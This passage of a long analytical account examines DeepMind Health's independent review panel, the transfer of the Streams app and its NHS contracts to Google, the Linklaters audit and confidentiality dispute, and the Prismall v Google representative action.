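| Consult the medical royal colleges early | Had already met many of them | Had consulted several colleges, charities and research funders |
| Urgently develop a public engagement strategy | Agreed that this was a priority | Far more engagement, but little about Google |
| Consider the effects on performance management and litigation | Answered that Streams was no different from existing systems | Had not designed Streams to monitor staff; could supply logs for legal cases |
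| Appoint reviewers for three years, with staggered terms | Agreed | One-year appointments, with up to three years suggested |

The promise on contracts is the clearest success. It was specific, anyone could check it, and DeepMind kept it. It was also fairly easy to keep, because the company had already published its contracts with the Royal Free, Imperial and Taunton hospitals.

The panel also helped improve the product. It commissioned a usability review from Hu-Tech, a consultancy that studies how people make mistakes with equipment. By 2018 DeepMind had added a warning for when a phone loses its signal. It had also replaced an ambiguous yes-or-no button, which asked clinicians whether they would see a patient, with three clearer options. DeepMind had a commercial reason to welcome this kind of advice, since a safer app is easier to sell.

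On security, the panel described unfinished work as finished. In 2018 it wrote that DeepMind "has now dealt with these issues" and saw no need for another audit that year. But in its response, printed just above that statement, DeepMind described several of the fixes as planned. It had not yet arranged to wipe sensitive data from memory, and it was waiting for changes to outside software before it could remove an old encryption method. A year earlier the panel had especially endorsed First Base's advice to keep testing regularly. None of these weaknesses was serious, though, and skipping an audit may have been a sensible use of a small budget.

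DeepMind was also slow to deliver a tool that could have made the panel less necessary. Verifiable Data Audit was a planned logging system that would record every use of patient data in a form nobody could alter, so that hospitals, and eventually other outsiders, could check what the company had done. In 2017, DeepMind Health promised to begin launching it "later this year". In June 2018, it still described the system as in development.

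Simon Denegri, the panel's outside reviewer, thought DeepMind had taken "a leadership position in its own field" on public engagement. DeepMind had held a day-long summit and set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers. But the panel found the gap in DeepMind's explanation of its relationship with Google as conspicuous as it had been the year before.

### Twelve principles and no business model

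The first report had mostly reacted to things DeepMind had already done. In its second, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles against which it would judge the company every year. A company in healthcare technology should:

1. see that the patients and health services who supply data benefit from what it learns;
2. engage with patients, practitioners and the public;
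3. design products that make it easy for staff to do the right thing;
4. produce and share evidence that its products work;
5. promote competition, and build systems that work with other companies' products;
6. be a model employer;
7. obey the letter and spirit of the law, including tax law;
8. protect patients' privacy;
9. keep data secure;
10. be open about its work and contracts;
11. avoid excessive profits from the public sector and, as far as possible, open its books on contracts;
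12. let staff raise concerns without fear.

DeepMind agreed to the scheme and assessed itself against each principle. Some principles were precise enough to show when an answer was incomplete. On profit, DeepMind wrote that it would charge hospitals a fair fee, tie payments to measured improvements where possible, and reinvest its profits, but it did not mention opening its accounts to inspection. On the law, it described its legal and safety teams but did not mention tax. The panel printed these answers without grading them, so readers had to notice the omissions themselves.

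None of the 12 principles covered a parent company's power over its subsidiary, probably because the reviewers wrote them for any firm in the field, large or small. The framework they meant to use every year therefore omitted their greatest worry about DeepMind, which they discussed separately in a chapter on money.

The published contracts showed that DeepMind had done most of its hospital work for free, and the panel wanted to know how DeepMind Health would eventually make money. It might gain experience in Britain and make its profits abroad. Its purpose might be to improve the reputation of DeepMind or Alphabet, to draw customers to other Google services such as cloud storage, or perhaps even to do charitable work. The panel saw no sign that it planned to sell patient data or use the data for advertising, and the contracts restricted how it could use the data. But the panel could not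 tell the public what the plan was, because DeepMind had not settled it.

DeepMind's undecided business model matters to hospitals, which may come to rely on a free service before they know the price. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018), Huppert was glad that DeepMind meant to charge something, because he wanted the service to last, but warned that the NHS could become locked in to a system it couldn't afford. The panel took some comfort from DeepMind's use of open data standards, which would make it easier to switch suppliers. An undecided business model also makes a company's promises harder to assess, because outsiders can't tell which ones will become expensive to keep until they know how the company will earn money.

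The panel also examined the wording of DeepMind's best-known promise, stated on its website, that "data will never be connected to Google accounts or services". In a new breast-screening project, DeepMind was working with Google's AI health researchers and would use a Google cloud service. The panel didn't think this broke the promise, because the mammograms carried no identifying details and many large companies use Google's cloud for its security. But it observed that some people might think it did.

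The word "connected" made DeepMind's promise ambiguous. DeepMind could store the data on Google's servers and keep its promise if the word meant only that nobody would match a patient's record with that patient's Google account, but not if it ruled out all Google services. The panel asked DeepMind to explain the phrase in simple language and to specify what data it could ever transfer to other parts of Alphabet.

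### Whether Alphabet could overrule DeepMind Health

In the same chapter, in the most perceptive passage of either report, the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo. The law would still apply, but the panel asked "could this all be ended?" about the many DeepMind commitments that went further than the law required.

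The panel encouraged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and the rest of DeepMind. It formally recommended looking for ways to make public commitments reliable, "even where they are not legally binding", after a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. Huppert was blunter with Bloomberg. Suleyman had given assurances that DeepMind handled data independently of Google and Alphabet, but he might leave. Huppert said the company had to make the commitments binding and public, because people could not otherwise be certain they would last.

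The reviewers identified the weakness correctly, but their recommendation was much vaguer than their diagnosis. It asked DeepMind only to "investigate" ways of binding itself, proposed no legal device and set no deadline. Anyone could check whether DeepMind had published its contracts, as the panel also asked, but a company could investigate ways of binding itself for years and still be following the recommendation.

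DeepMind replied on the day the report came out. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), it promised to share the business model once it was "further ahead", test the app with more clinicians and patients, maintain high standards of data governance and address the lack of diversity in its patient group. The reply did not cover how DeepMind's commitments would survive a new leader or a decision by Alphabet.

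King came closest to answering the panel when he said that DeepMind would look for ways to be clearer about the "binding legal frameworks" behind its NHS work. Hospitals controlled their data, and DeepMind could use them only on the hospitals' instructions. This is a substantial answer for patient records, because a contract with a hospital does not lapse when an executive resigns. But the panel had asked about promises that were not legally binding. A year earlier, for example, Suleyman and King (2017) had promised in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* to continue "to invite people of integrity to challenge and give feedback on our work", and no hospital could enforce that promise.

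King's list included only some of the recommendations that DeepMind planned to work on in the following months, so leaving one out wasn't a refusal. DeepMind may not have been able to adopt the omitted recommendation alone, since any arrangement that bound Alphabet would have needed Alphabet's agreement. If so, that was worth telling the public.

### The new rules

By 2018 the panel also had new rules for itself, some of which it had requested. In 2017 the reviewers had complained that the unpaid work was unsustainable, especially for those without an employer willing to donate their time. They considered asking a foundation to pay them, having DeepMind give to charity in return for their work, or carrying on unpaid, but preferred a modest honorarium from DeepMind.

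DeepMind agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS, which they could keep or give away. The chair was to receive more. At the standard rate, payments to nine reviewers come to about £55,000 a year, more than the panel's original budget. In return, each reviewer had to attend at least three of the four yearly meetings.

The £6,157 honorarium probably did more good than harm. It was unlikely to buy the silence of people with established careers, and without it only those who could afford to work for nothing could serve. But when the panel asked for payment in 2017, it did so on the condition that payment come with fixed terms of office and "more independent appointment". The reviewers were paid, but they didn't really get fixed terms or more independent appointment.

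The reviewers had asked for three-year terms, arguing that one year was too short to understand such a complex subject, and DeepMind Health accepted this in July 2017. Under the rules reported in 2018, however, it would appoint reviewers for one year, with a "suggested" total of up to three. This was a retreat from what DeepMind had accepted, though not from the original arrangement, which also had one-year terms. A reviewer who expects to need reappointment within a year has some reason to be careful about criticizing the company.

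The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers together, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. Suleyman, who held that job, had picked the first nine reviewers alone, so the chair's new role was a small improvement. But the executive whose work the panel examined could still veto any candidate. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, had suggested an open application process the year before, in comments collected by the Science Media Centre.

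The last change limited a freedom that the panel had been proud of. At DeepMind's request, reviewers now had to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything about their work other than the annual report, so that it could respond. DeepMind could not block publication, and there is a good case for letting a company correct mistakes before they appear in print, particularly after the confusion at the 2017 briefing. But if the reviewers discovered on a Monday that DeepMind was about to break a promise, they could not publish until the following Monday, while DeepMind could make its own announcement that afternoon.

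The panel agreed to all these rules, which made it easier to run and somewhat more dependent on DeepMind. The main defects are the one-year terms and the executive's final say, because they would matter most if the company ever wanted a quieter panel. There is no evidence that DeepMind used them to quiet the panel. Three reviewers were leaving, and their replacements included David Lock, a senior barrister, and Jeremy Taylor of the patients' organisation National Voices. Huppert stepped down as chair under a term limit the panel had set for itself.

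### Praise and criticism

Shah praised DeepMind for giving the panel its own budget, "unfettered access" and freedom from non-disclosure agreements, and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same. In 2017 the panel knew of no other company with a similar body, and a year later it knew of only one, the Guardian Council at Yoti, a digital identity firm. Nicola Perrin, head of Understanding Patient Data, an initiative that explains how health services use records, thought the reviewers had worked hard to demonstrate their independence and had "not been afraid to ask critical questions".

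Quartz reported that privacy experts, including Jon Baines, chair of the National Association of Data Protection Officers, generally approved of the panel's first report but wanted DeepMind to appoint a data protection specialist to the panel. None of the nine members was one, although the problem at the Royal Free had been data protection. The panel could hire a lawyer to answer its questions, but a specialist member might have helped it choose better ones.

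The harshest response came from medConfidential. Its coordinator, Phil Booth, said the panel's way of not criticising DeepMind was to "avoid looking at all the things where DeepMind did anything wrong". The group objected in particular to the panel's call for a new mechanism to let companies test products without exposing confidential records. It said DeepMind hadn't used the methods that already existed, such as the test environment offered by Cerner, a supplier of record systems whose software the Royal Free used.

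It also published an email Huppert had sent it on 6 July 2016, on behalf of the panel. Huppert wrote that one of the panel's roles was to confirm that DeepMind's use of patient data met "the highest ethical and regulatory standards", and that DeepMind had so far been honest in its public and private comments. The panel was then only weeks old, by the Science Media Centre's dating. The regulator's investigation had barely started, and the panel had no good reason to vouch for the company so early. The panel declined to give a judgement on the data transfer a year later, when it might have been able to give an informed one.

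medConfidential overstated its case in places. It called DeepMind itself "in clear breach" of privacy law, when the Commissioner had ruled only against the hospital. But Booth's main complaint about the first report is largely right. The reviewers examined encryption, surgical gloves and the design of buttons in detail and passed over the decision that had made them necessary.

The complaint applies less to the second report. By then the reviewers were publicly asking how DeepMind would make money, whether it was keeping its promise about Google, and whether Alphabet could cancel DeepMind's commitments. DeepMind was paying for the inquiry, and although these questions were unwelcome, it did not stop the panel from publishing them. It did not give the panel an answer to the question about Alphabet.

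## The transfer to Google and the promises that went with it

In July 2016, while the Information Commissioner was investigating the Royal Free project, Mustafa Suleyman wrote in a blog post that DeepMind "operates autonomously from Google". He promised that patient data would "at no stage" be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", a passage later quoted in ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. Royal Free London made a similar promise when it announced its new contracts that November. Its press release, *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016), said that nobody could combine the data with Google's services or accounts "under any circumstances".

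On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) wrote in *Scaling Streams with Google* that Google had the scale and the experience of building "billion-user products" to take the app to hospitals around the world. Streams still used no AI, but they now wanted it to become an "AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". Google had just hired David Feinberg, an American hospital executive, to run its health work. The Streams team would stay in London under Dominic King, and the hospitals would keep control of their data. The announcement did not mention the promise of 2016 or the review panel.

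The Verge Today reported in *Privacy advocates sound the alarm after Google grabs DeepMind UK health app* (2018) that only the team working on commercial applications would move to Google, while research on eye disease and breast cancer would stay with DeepMind. But when DeepMind (2019) confirmed the following September that the transfer was complete, the research partnerships with Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals had moved too.

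### The end of the panel

King wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, a DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the panel "was a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and, because the unit would now be part of a global effort, was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future". Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up.

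The explanation is rather weak, because the Streams team was staying in London and its hospital partners were all in the NHS. A global unit might well need a different body to examine its work in other countries, but Google could have kept the panel for the British contracts and added another arrangement for the rest. Neither the 2018 announcement nor the 2019 one named a successor to the panel.

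Friction with the panel may also have contributed to the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that the reviewers and the company had disagreed over access to information, the force of the panel's recommendations and how independent DeepMind could remain from Google. The last two disputes are plausible, because the panel had no power to enforce anything and had publicly asked in 2018 whether Alphabet could cancel DeepMind's commitments. The dispute over access is more surprising, because outsiders had praised how much access the panel had. These disagreements gave DeepMind less reason to fight for the panel, but they don't show that it closed the panel to silence it.

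Several of the assurances given to patients depended on the panel. In a 2016 press release, the Royal Free said that DeepMind would log all access to the data, and that both the hospital and the nine reviewers could examine the logs. The reviewers would also commission experts to audit the software and data centres. The hospital announced a five-year partnership, but the reviewers were gone after little more than two years. The assurances lapsed without anyone formally revoking them, and the hospital had to do the checking without the reviewers.

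### Whether the promise was broken

Julia Powles, who had worked with Hal Hodson on a study of the original deal, had no doubt that DeepMind had broken its word. In a tweet quoted in Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*, she called the announcement "trust demolition". She argued that DeepMind had said it would never connect Streams with Google, yet "the whole Streams app is now a Google product". She called arguing over the exact meaning of the words a "sleight of hand".

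DeepMind replied that the transfer did not affect patient data. King wrote that neither DeepMind nor Google owned the data, and that the company processed it on the hospitals' instructions and did "nothing more". A spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the contracts and their restrictions were "still in force and unchanged". The company also said it would keep the data "strictly separate" from other Google projects and products.

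The exact wording matters, whatever Powles thought of the argument, because the parts of the promise did not all turn out the same way. If it meant only that nobody would match a patient's hospital record with the same person's searches or emails, there is no public evidence that DeepMind or Google ever broke it. The hospital's version, despite the words "under any circumstances", also ruled out only *combining* the data with Google services, and a company can run an app without combining its data with anything else.

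But Suleyman's version went further. He began by saying that DeepMind was autonomous, and he said that nobody would link *or associate* the data with Google's *products or services*. Records held in a Google app, run by a Google team, seem to be associated with a Google product. He may have been thinking of consumer products such as Gmail, but he chose broad words to reassure people who didn't trust Google.

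In November 2018, King said that "at this stage" no contract had moved to Google and the data were stored where they had always been. In September 2019, the Royal Free transferred its contract to Google and said it would move Streams onto Google's cloud platform to make the app more resilient and extend it to Barnet Hospital, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). The review panel had earlier accepted the use of a Google cloud service in the breast-screening project, partly because the mammograms carried no identifying details. That reason didn't apply to Streams, which couldn't work without identifying patients.

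As far as anyone outside knows, the company kept its promise about Google accounts. It dropped the promise about products and services, at least on the ordinary meaning of those words. King instead promised that what Suleyman had ruled out entirely would not happen without the hospitals' consent. This new promise was easier to enforce because it rested on contracts, but it did not protect patients if a hospital agreed.

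Phil Booth of medConfidential made a different criticism, that DeepMind's staff had promised to keep the data from Google, so its owners had "handed the Health team to Google, data included". On this view, the staff may have been sincere, but they had promised something they had no power to guarantee. The panel had warned of this in 2018, and also of what a change of leadership might undo. DeepMind abandoned its separation from Google under its existing leadership, and Suleyman signed the announcement himself. He was on leave by the time the transfer was complete, according to Business Insider's *Google is finally absorbing a healthcare business*.

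### Asking the hospitals

The hospitals had contracts with DeepMind Technologies, and Google wanted a new company, Google Health UK, to take over those contracts. A company normally can't transfer its contractual duties to another company unless the other side agrees. Taunton and Somerset, one of the trusts, said it had "novated" its agreements, meaning that everyone involved had agreed to replace one party with another.

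So each trust could veto the transfer of its own contract, because the transfer changed the company named on it. If Google had left the contracts with DeepMind Technologies and told that company's managers what to do, the trusts would probably have had no say, unless their contracts specifically covered a change of control.

The process took ten months. Five trusts agreed: the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields, and University College London Hospitals. Yeovil District Hospital declined. The new company registered with the data protection regulator on 13 September 2019, five days before DeepMind announced that the transfer was complete. The register entry, ICO's *Google Health UK Limited*, lists Google LLC in California as the company's data protection officer, whose job is to monitor compliance with the law.

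King had also said that nothing would change until the trusts had undertaken "any necessary engagement, including with patients". When DeepMind announced the completed transfer, it said it had given its partners time to ask questions and decide whether to continue. It did not say whether anyone had consulted patients.

Sam Smith of medConfidential pointed out in 2018 that trusts such as the Royal Free could leave under break clauses in their contracts, but this would embarrass both the NHS and DeepMind. A hospital that had spent three years defending the partnership to regulators and the press would have found it awkward to announce that it no longer trusted its partner. The hospital also had a reason to stay, because clinicians were using the app on the wards and it wanted more of them to have it.

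The Royal Free was less dependent on Streams than hospitals often are on their software. *Key Q&A for media*, a briefing for the launch of the 2016 contracts, said that the app would supplement existing systems and that the hospital would not turn any of them off. Clinicians could still look up the same information the old way. If the hospital had stopped using Streams, it would have lost some speed and convenience but not its records.

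The decisions of the six trusts are hard to interpret. Only the Royal Free and Imperial were using Streams by September 2019, and both agreed to the transfer. Taunton had stopped using the app after a pilot in 2018 but also agreed, with two years of its contract left, so dependence on the app can't explain its choice. Yeovil refused because, by its own account, it had tested Streams and found it "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". It is sometimes presented as the hospital that stood up to Google, but it would remain an "anchor partner" of Google Health. Its refusal shows that a trust could decline without any obvious penalty, but not that a trust would decline on privacy grounds or while relying on the app.

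The trusts may have used their veto to bargain for stricter terms, but this is difficult to check. DeepMind had published its NHS contracts, with some redactions, and promised in 2017 to publish all future ones, but it is unclear whether Google continued to do so. In 2019 the Royal Free added a short update to its old web pages saying that it had replaced its 2016 agreements, but did not mention publishing the new ones. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) likewise reported the transfer without saying where the public could read the terms. The 2016 contracts expressly restricted combining the data, and the public cannot tell whether that restriction survived without seeing the contracts that replaced them.

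### What became of Streams

In August 2021, Google confirmed that it was shutting down Streams. Nearly all the trusts had reportedly stopped using it already, according to Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*. The Royal Free was still using it and would continue "for the near future", though its five-year partnership was close to its end. Google had decided to focus on one clinical tool, Care Studio, which it was testing in American hospitals. Telecare Aware's *Another Google termination* noted that the AI features announced in 2018 had never arrived.

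By then researchers had published evaluations of whether the app helped patients. Helping patients was also part of the deal, since the hospital had justified sharing its records by the good that Streams would do. In 2016 the Royal Free expected "an immediate improvement in AKI-related patient safety and outcomes" (AKI is acute kidney injury) and hoped to free more than half a million hours of staff time a year.

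*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* compared adults admitted as emergencies with kidney injury before (May 2016 to January 2017) and after (May to September 2017) the hospital introduced Streams. It used another hospital without Streams as a control. The main outcome was whether patients' creatinine had returned to within 120% of its normal level by the time they went home. The researchers also measured survival at 30 days, dialysis and similar treatment, admission to intensive care or a kidney unit, worsening of the injury, and length of stay.

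None of these outcomes showed a step change when the app arrived. Some trends at the Royal Free improved slightly. The odds ratio was 1.04 for kidney recovery (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.08), where 1 would mean no change, and 0.95 for admission to intensive care or a kidney unit (0.90 to 1.00). But the difference between the two hospitals in the trend for recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the difference for admissions was also compatible with no effect.

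*Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* also found no significant effect on kidney recovery or the other clinical outcomes it set out to measure. The average cost of an admission fell significantly, but the researchers couldn't say why. They had left out the price of the technology, and calculated that the hospital would save money only if Streams cost less than about £1,600 per patient stay.

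The published evidence doesn't show the immediate improvement in patients' health that the hospital had predicted. This doesn't prove that Streams was useless, because the follow-up was short. The app was also only one part of a package that included a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, which makes it harder to tell whether the app itself had any effect. Many nurses and doctors liked Streams, and it may have saved them time.

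The hospital had said that DeepMind would return or destroy the data by 2021 unless the partners extended their agreement. The hospital estimated that this covered about two million records. A promise to delete data is unusually hard for patients to check, because they cannot inspect a company's servers and a hospital that receives confirmation need not publish it. No public audit shows what happened to the Royal Free's records after the app closed. The end of the panel also mattered because the reviewers had a budget to commission this kind of inspection.

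### What Moorfields kept

Moorfields Eye Hospital got a more lasting benefit from its partnership. In 2016 it agreed to share about a million eye scans, with patients' identities removed, so that DeepMind could train an AI system to detect disease. By 2018 the system could recommend the right referral for more than 50 eye conditions with 94% accuracy, matching leading specialists.

The scans had been suitable for treating patients but not for machine learning, so DeepMind paid to clean, organise and label them. DeepMind's *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018) explained that Moorfields owned the improved database as a "non-commercial public asset". Moorfields researchers had already used it in nine other studies, and they could use DeepMind's trained model for non-commercial research. If the technology passed clinical trials, Moorfields could also use it free of charge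 at all 30 of its sites for at least five years.

Moorfields already had the database when the agreement moved to Google, and would keep it even if Google later changed its strategy. Its right to use a product for free was less certain to be of value, because somebody still had to turn the research into a product, run the trials and obtain regulatory approval. The announced terms did not oblige DeepMind or Google to do any of this, so if Google lost interest, it could leave Moorfields without a product to use and still not break its word.

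Moorfields had also told patients that nobody could link the scans with any other dataset. When the research ended, DeepMind would overwrite the data on its drives eight times and give the hospital a certificate of destruction, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Google DeepMind*. In November 2018, the hospital announced that the data would move to Google's cloud, where it could be accessed at first from the UK and the United States and perhaps later from elsewhere. The move didn't break the promise about linking. But a promise to overwrite particular drives suits a company's own machines better than a large shared cloud, and it would have been sensible to explain how deletion would now work.

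### Commercial pressure or ordinary reorganisation?

Google often reorganizes its teams, so the promises may have been broken because of office politics rather than money. In 2018 it was gathering scattered health projects under Feinberg. In 2021 it broke up the new division, according to ASCP's *Tech Giants Continue Efforts to Disrupt Healthcare Despite Google Health Shutdown* (2021). Feinberg, whose arrival DeepMind had given as a reason for optimism about the transfer, left to run Cerner, which supplied the Royal Free's record system.

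However, companies usually reorganise for commercial reasons, and DeepMind gave one when it said it wanted Streams to grow. It had acknowledged two years earlier that it was using the app's development to build a "commercial revenue framework", according to Silicon UK's *NHS Royal Free London Signs Five-Year Deal With Google's DeepMind*. The first team it planned to transfer was the one with a product to sell. If commercial pressure includes growth and the owner's strategy, it clearly helped cause the move.

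The evidence is much weaker for the critics' worst suspicion, that Google wanted the records themselves. Business Standard's *Data protection advocates cry foul as Google takes over health records* described the fear that the company might one day combine medical records with data from its search engine and Gmail, or turn them into expensive products. Google said it would keep the records ring-fenced. It then let Yeovil leave, allowed other contracts to run out and closed the Streams app less than two years after taking it over, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to exploit the records. Google said it had decided to close Streams before it broke up the health division, so the closure looks like a choice between products rather than a side effect of the reorganisation.

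Commercial strategy therefore explains why Streams moved and why it closed, but it explains the end of the panel much less well. The panel cost a little over £100,000 a year, including the reviewers' fees, a trivial sum for Google, and it had no power to block a sale or delay a launch. Google could have kept the panel and pursued the same growth plan. The most likely explanation is that the panel belonged to a unit that no longer existed, and nobody with the authority to save it had a strong enough reason to do so.

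## After the ruling: the audit and the patients' lawsuit

The review panel ended when DeepMind Health moved to Google, but two other checks on the Royal Free project did not depend on DeepMind's goodwill. One was the audit the hospital had promised the Information Commissioner in its 2017 undertaking. The other was a lawsuit a patient brought against Google and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. Both began after the regulator had found a breach, but neither settled whether DeepMind had taken the records lawfully.

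### The hospital's audit

The Royal Free commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which finished its report in May 2018. The hospital published the report the next month. Linklaters' *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018) gives the main conclusion that the hospital's use of Streams "is lawful and complies with data protection laws", though it could improve in places.

Computer Weekly contrasted the audit's conclusion with the Commissioner's ruling of less than a year before. On data protection, the two conclusions are compatible because they concern different periods. The Commissioner ruled on the records that the hospital sent in 2015 and on the testing that followed, which took place before any clinician relied on the app. DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* describes the audit's subject as the hospital's "current data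 processing arrangements". By 2018, the app was in daily use under the stricter contracts of 2016.

The audit provided outside evidence about one of DeepMind's promises. In 2016 the company had said it was building only a kidney app, but its first contract allowed much more, and the public could not check this claim. Royal Free London reported that the auditors found DeepMind had used patient information only to provide Streams and only under the hospital's direction. The auditors also confirmed that Streams used no AI and found no reason to doubt that the data was secure. The hospital had an interest in a good result, but it published the full report, so critics could examine the reasoning.

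Three recommendations concerned DeepMind. The first was to add a contract clause requiring DeepMind to tell the hospital if it thought an instruction broke data protection law. DeepMind agreed to this and called it "a minor amendment", though it could have mattered a great deal in 2015. The second was to keep auditing the activity of staff with remote access to the systems. The third was to terminate the memorandum of January 2016, in which the partners had planned a much wider collaboration. DeepMind agreed, saying the memorandum was no longer relevant.

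### Whose view of confidentiality counts

The auditors did revisit the testing when they considered confidentiality, and they contradicted the regulator. The High Court judgment *Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023) records their conclusion that the hospital had not breached its duty of confidence to patients by testing or operating Streams. Judges developed this duty separately from the data protection acts, but an organisation that breaches it is not processing data lawfully under those acts. Part of the Commissioner's ruling was therefore wrong if Linklaters was right about confidentiality.

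Linklaters argued that a hospital breaches confidence only if the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional and causes some detriment. It also argued that testing the app counted as providing care, since the only purpose was eventually to use it for those patients. On this approach, a doctor who gives records to a software company to improve treatment may not breach confidence, even if the patients would be astonished to hear of it.

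In *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London NHS Hospital*, Denham (2018) asked Fiona Caldicott for her opinion of this argument. Denham wrote that she knew of no specific guidance on how health organisations could avoid breaching confidence when introducing technology like Streams.

Replying as National Data Guardian, Caldicott (2018) expressed "fundamental disagreement". The audit relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case about anonymised information decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. In later cases, she wrote, the courts had moved towards asking what the patient would reasonably expect. She also rejected the need to show detriment, and repeated that using 1.6 million identifiable records for safety testing was not direct care. Even for the live app, she questioned whether it was proportionate to hold so many people's records when relatively few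 would benefit. She compared this to "risk stratification", in which a health service searches a large population's records for the few people at high risk.

Caldicott acknowledged that she had no power to rule on the common law and that there was little case law on the limits of implied consent. But she had the better argument. A test based on the views of a reasonable professional is stricter than one based on whether the doctors involved were sincere, but under both, the sharing of a patient's confidential information is judged from the point of view of the people who want to share it.

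medConfidential complained that DeepMind was defending its data by "pointing at different justifications each time". The audit was the hospital's, so the complaint is not entirely fair to DeepMind. But the justification had certainly shifted. In 2016 the hospital had first told Caldicott that the data were only for direct care, and later that it had used them for testing. Now its auditors said that testing was itself a form of care.

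The ICO did not publicly endorse the audit's legal theory. Its deputy commissioner, Steve Wood, said the hospital should address the compliance issues "swiftly and robustly", according to IAPP's *NHS releases audit on use of Streams app*. A list released by the National Data Guardian (2019) shows that the ICO and the Guardian's office were still exchanging emails about confidentiality in February 2019.

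In July 2019, two years after the ruling, the ICO closed the matter. It recognised that the hospital had completed every action in the undertaking and said it had "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing of personal data within Streams". Like the audit, this statement covered only current processing. Two months later the hospital moved its contract to Google, which took over the processing that the ICO had cleared.

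### Suing for 1.6 million people

Andrew Prismall had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free. His law firm, Mishcon de Reya, had expected in 2017 that the ICO would impose a fine close to the maximum. The commercial company LCM Funding UK financed the case.

Prismall used a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the "same interest" in a claim. The others don't have to agree to the case or even know about it, but the result binds them unless the court lets them opt out. This kind of action is useful when a company may have wronged many people slightly. Few patients would hire a lawyer over a claim worth a few hundred pounds, but a funder might finance 1.6 million such claims together.

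The "same interest" rule protects absent members by barring their representative from advancing some members' claims at the expense of others. A defence that applies only to some members, such as a missed deadline, need not defeat the whole action. But Prismall's lawyers accepted that every member must have a realistic claim to begin with.

Prismall first sued in September 2021 under data protection law. That November the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*, a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. Lloyd wanted the same compensation for each user solely for losing control of their data. The court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated people for material damage or distress, not for loss of control alone. It also held that the claim did not show enough about any one user, since the group included people who had visited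 a single relevant website once and received no targeted advertisement.

Prismall dropped his claim in January 2022 and brought a new one in April for misuse of private information. Judges developed this civil wrong from the right to respect for private life. The claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the court then considers whether another interest outweighs it. Brick Court Chambers' *Scope for representative proceedings for misuse of private information* (2023) explains that *Lloyd* seemed to leave this route open because courts award damages for loss of control itself in such claims. The new claim also avoided the question of whether DeepMind was a data controller or only a processor, a distinction that had kept the company outside the regulator's ruling.

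But whether someone can expect privacy usually depends on their circumstances, so Prismall's lawyers gave up claims for individual patients' distress or for especially sensitive records. They sought damages only for the minimum harm that everyone in the group had suffered. They also accepted that clinicians' use of Streams from February 2017 was direct care. They complained that DeepMind had obtained the records under a contract with wider commercial purposes, stored them before it needed them, and used them to develop the app and its own business.

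### Colin and Nadia

Two invented patients illustrate what happened to the claim. Colin goes to the Royal Free's emergency department with a sore ankle. He gives the receptionist his name and part of his address, posts about the ankle on social media, tires of waiting and goes home. The hospital's system records little more than his arrival. Nadia has had kidney disease and HIV for years and has told almost nobody. The hospital holds hundreds of messages about her tests and admissions. In October 2015 the hospital sends both patients' records to DeepMind. Software converts them into the app's format, but nobody opens them before the launch.

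If Nadia sued alone, a judge could consider her diagnosis, the amount of information and the fact that she had kept it secret. In a representative action, her lawyers must ignore all of this because Colin doesn't share it, and the court has to ask whether Colin could win.

Williams, the High Court judge, decided in May 2023 that a patient like Colin had no realistic prospect of success. Colin's record was bland, he had made the same information public, DeepMind had stored the record securely, and he had suffered nothing beyond losing control of his information. If the lawyers relied on Nadia's record instead, the two patients would no longer have the same interest. So Williams struck out the claim for everybody.

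Williams's second reason was that Colin would receive no more than a nominal sum even if he won. The hospital had to load the records into Streams before clinicians could use it, so he could be compensated only for the extra months of storage.

Williams accepted that some people, such as patients who had died before the transfer, would be easy to exclude from the group. Patients like Colin were harder to exclude, because sensitivity and publicity are matters of degree and the lawyers did not know who most of the patients were or what each had posted online. Any narrower group would probably still have contained someone with a weak claim. She refused to give Prismall time to redraft.

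Colin is not a typical patient. Linklaters had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, although a few people with chronic illnesses could account for many of them. Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop Streams and gave evidence for the defendants, said that single visits were "not at all unusual" and that people often left without seeing a clinician. Under the "same interest" rule, one patient like Colin was enough, regardless of how many others there were.

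### The arguments on each side

Prismall's lawyers tried to save Colin's claim by arguing more broadly that patients can always expect privacy in information that arises from their relationship with a doctor, unless someone uses it for direct care. They said people need to trust that what they tell a hospital will stay there, whether or not a particular record is embarrassing. They also pointed out that the patients had had no chance to object.

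Google and DeepMind replied that the law protects people only against reasonably serious intrusions. They said they had kept the data secure and separate from their other data, and had never pursued the wider plans in the contract. They also pointed out that some patients had made their treatment public. According to Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google*, their examples included a press interview in which Prismall discussed his liver transplant.

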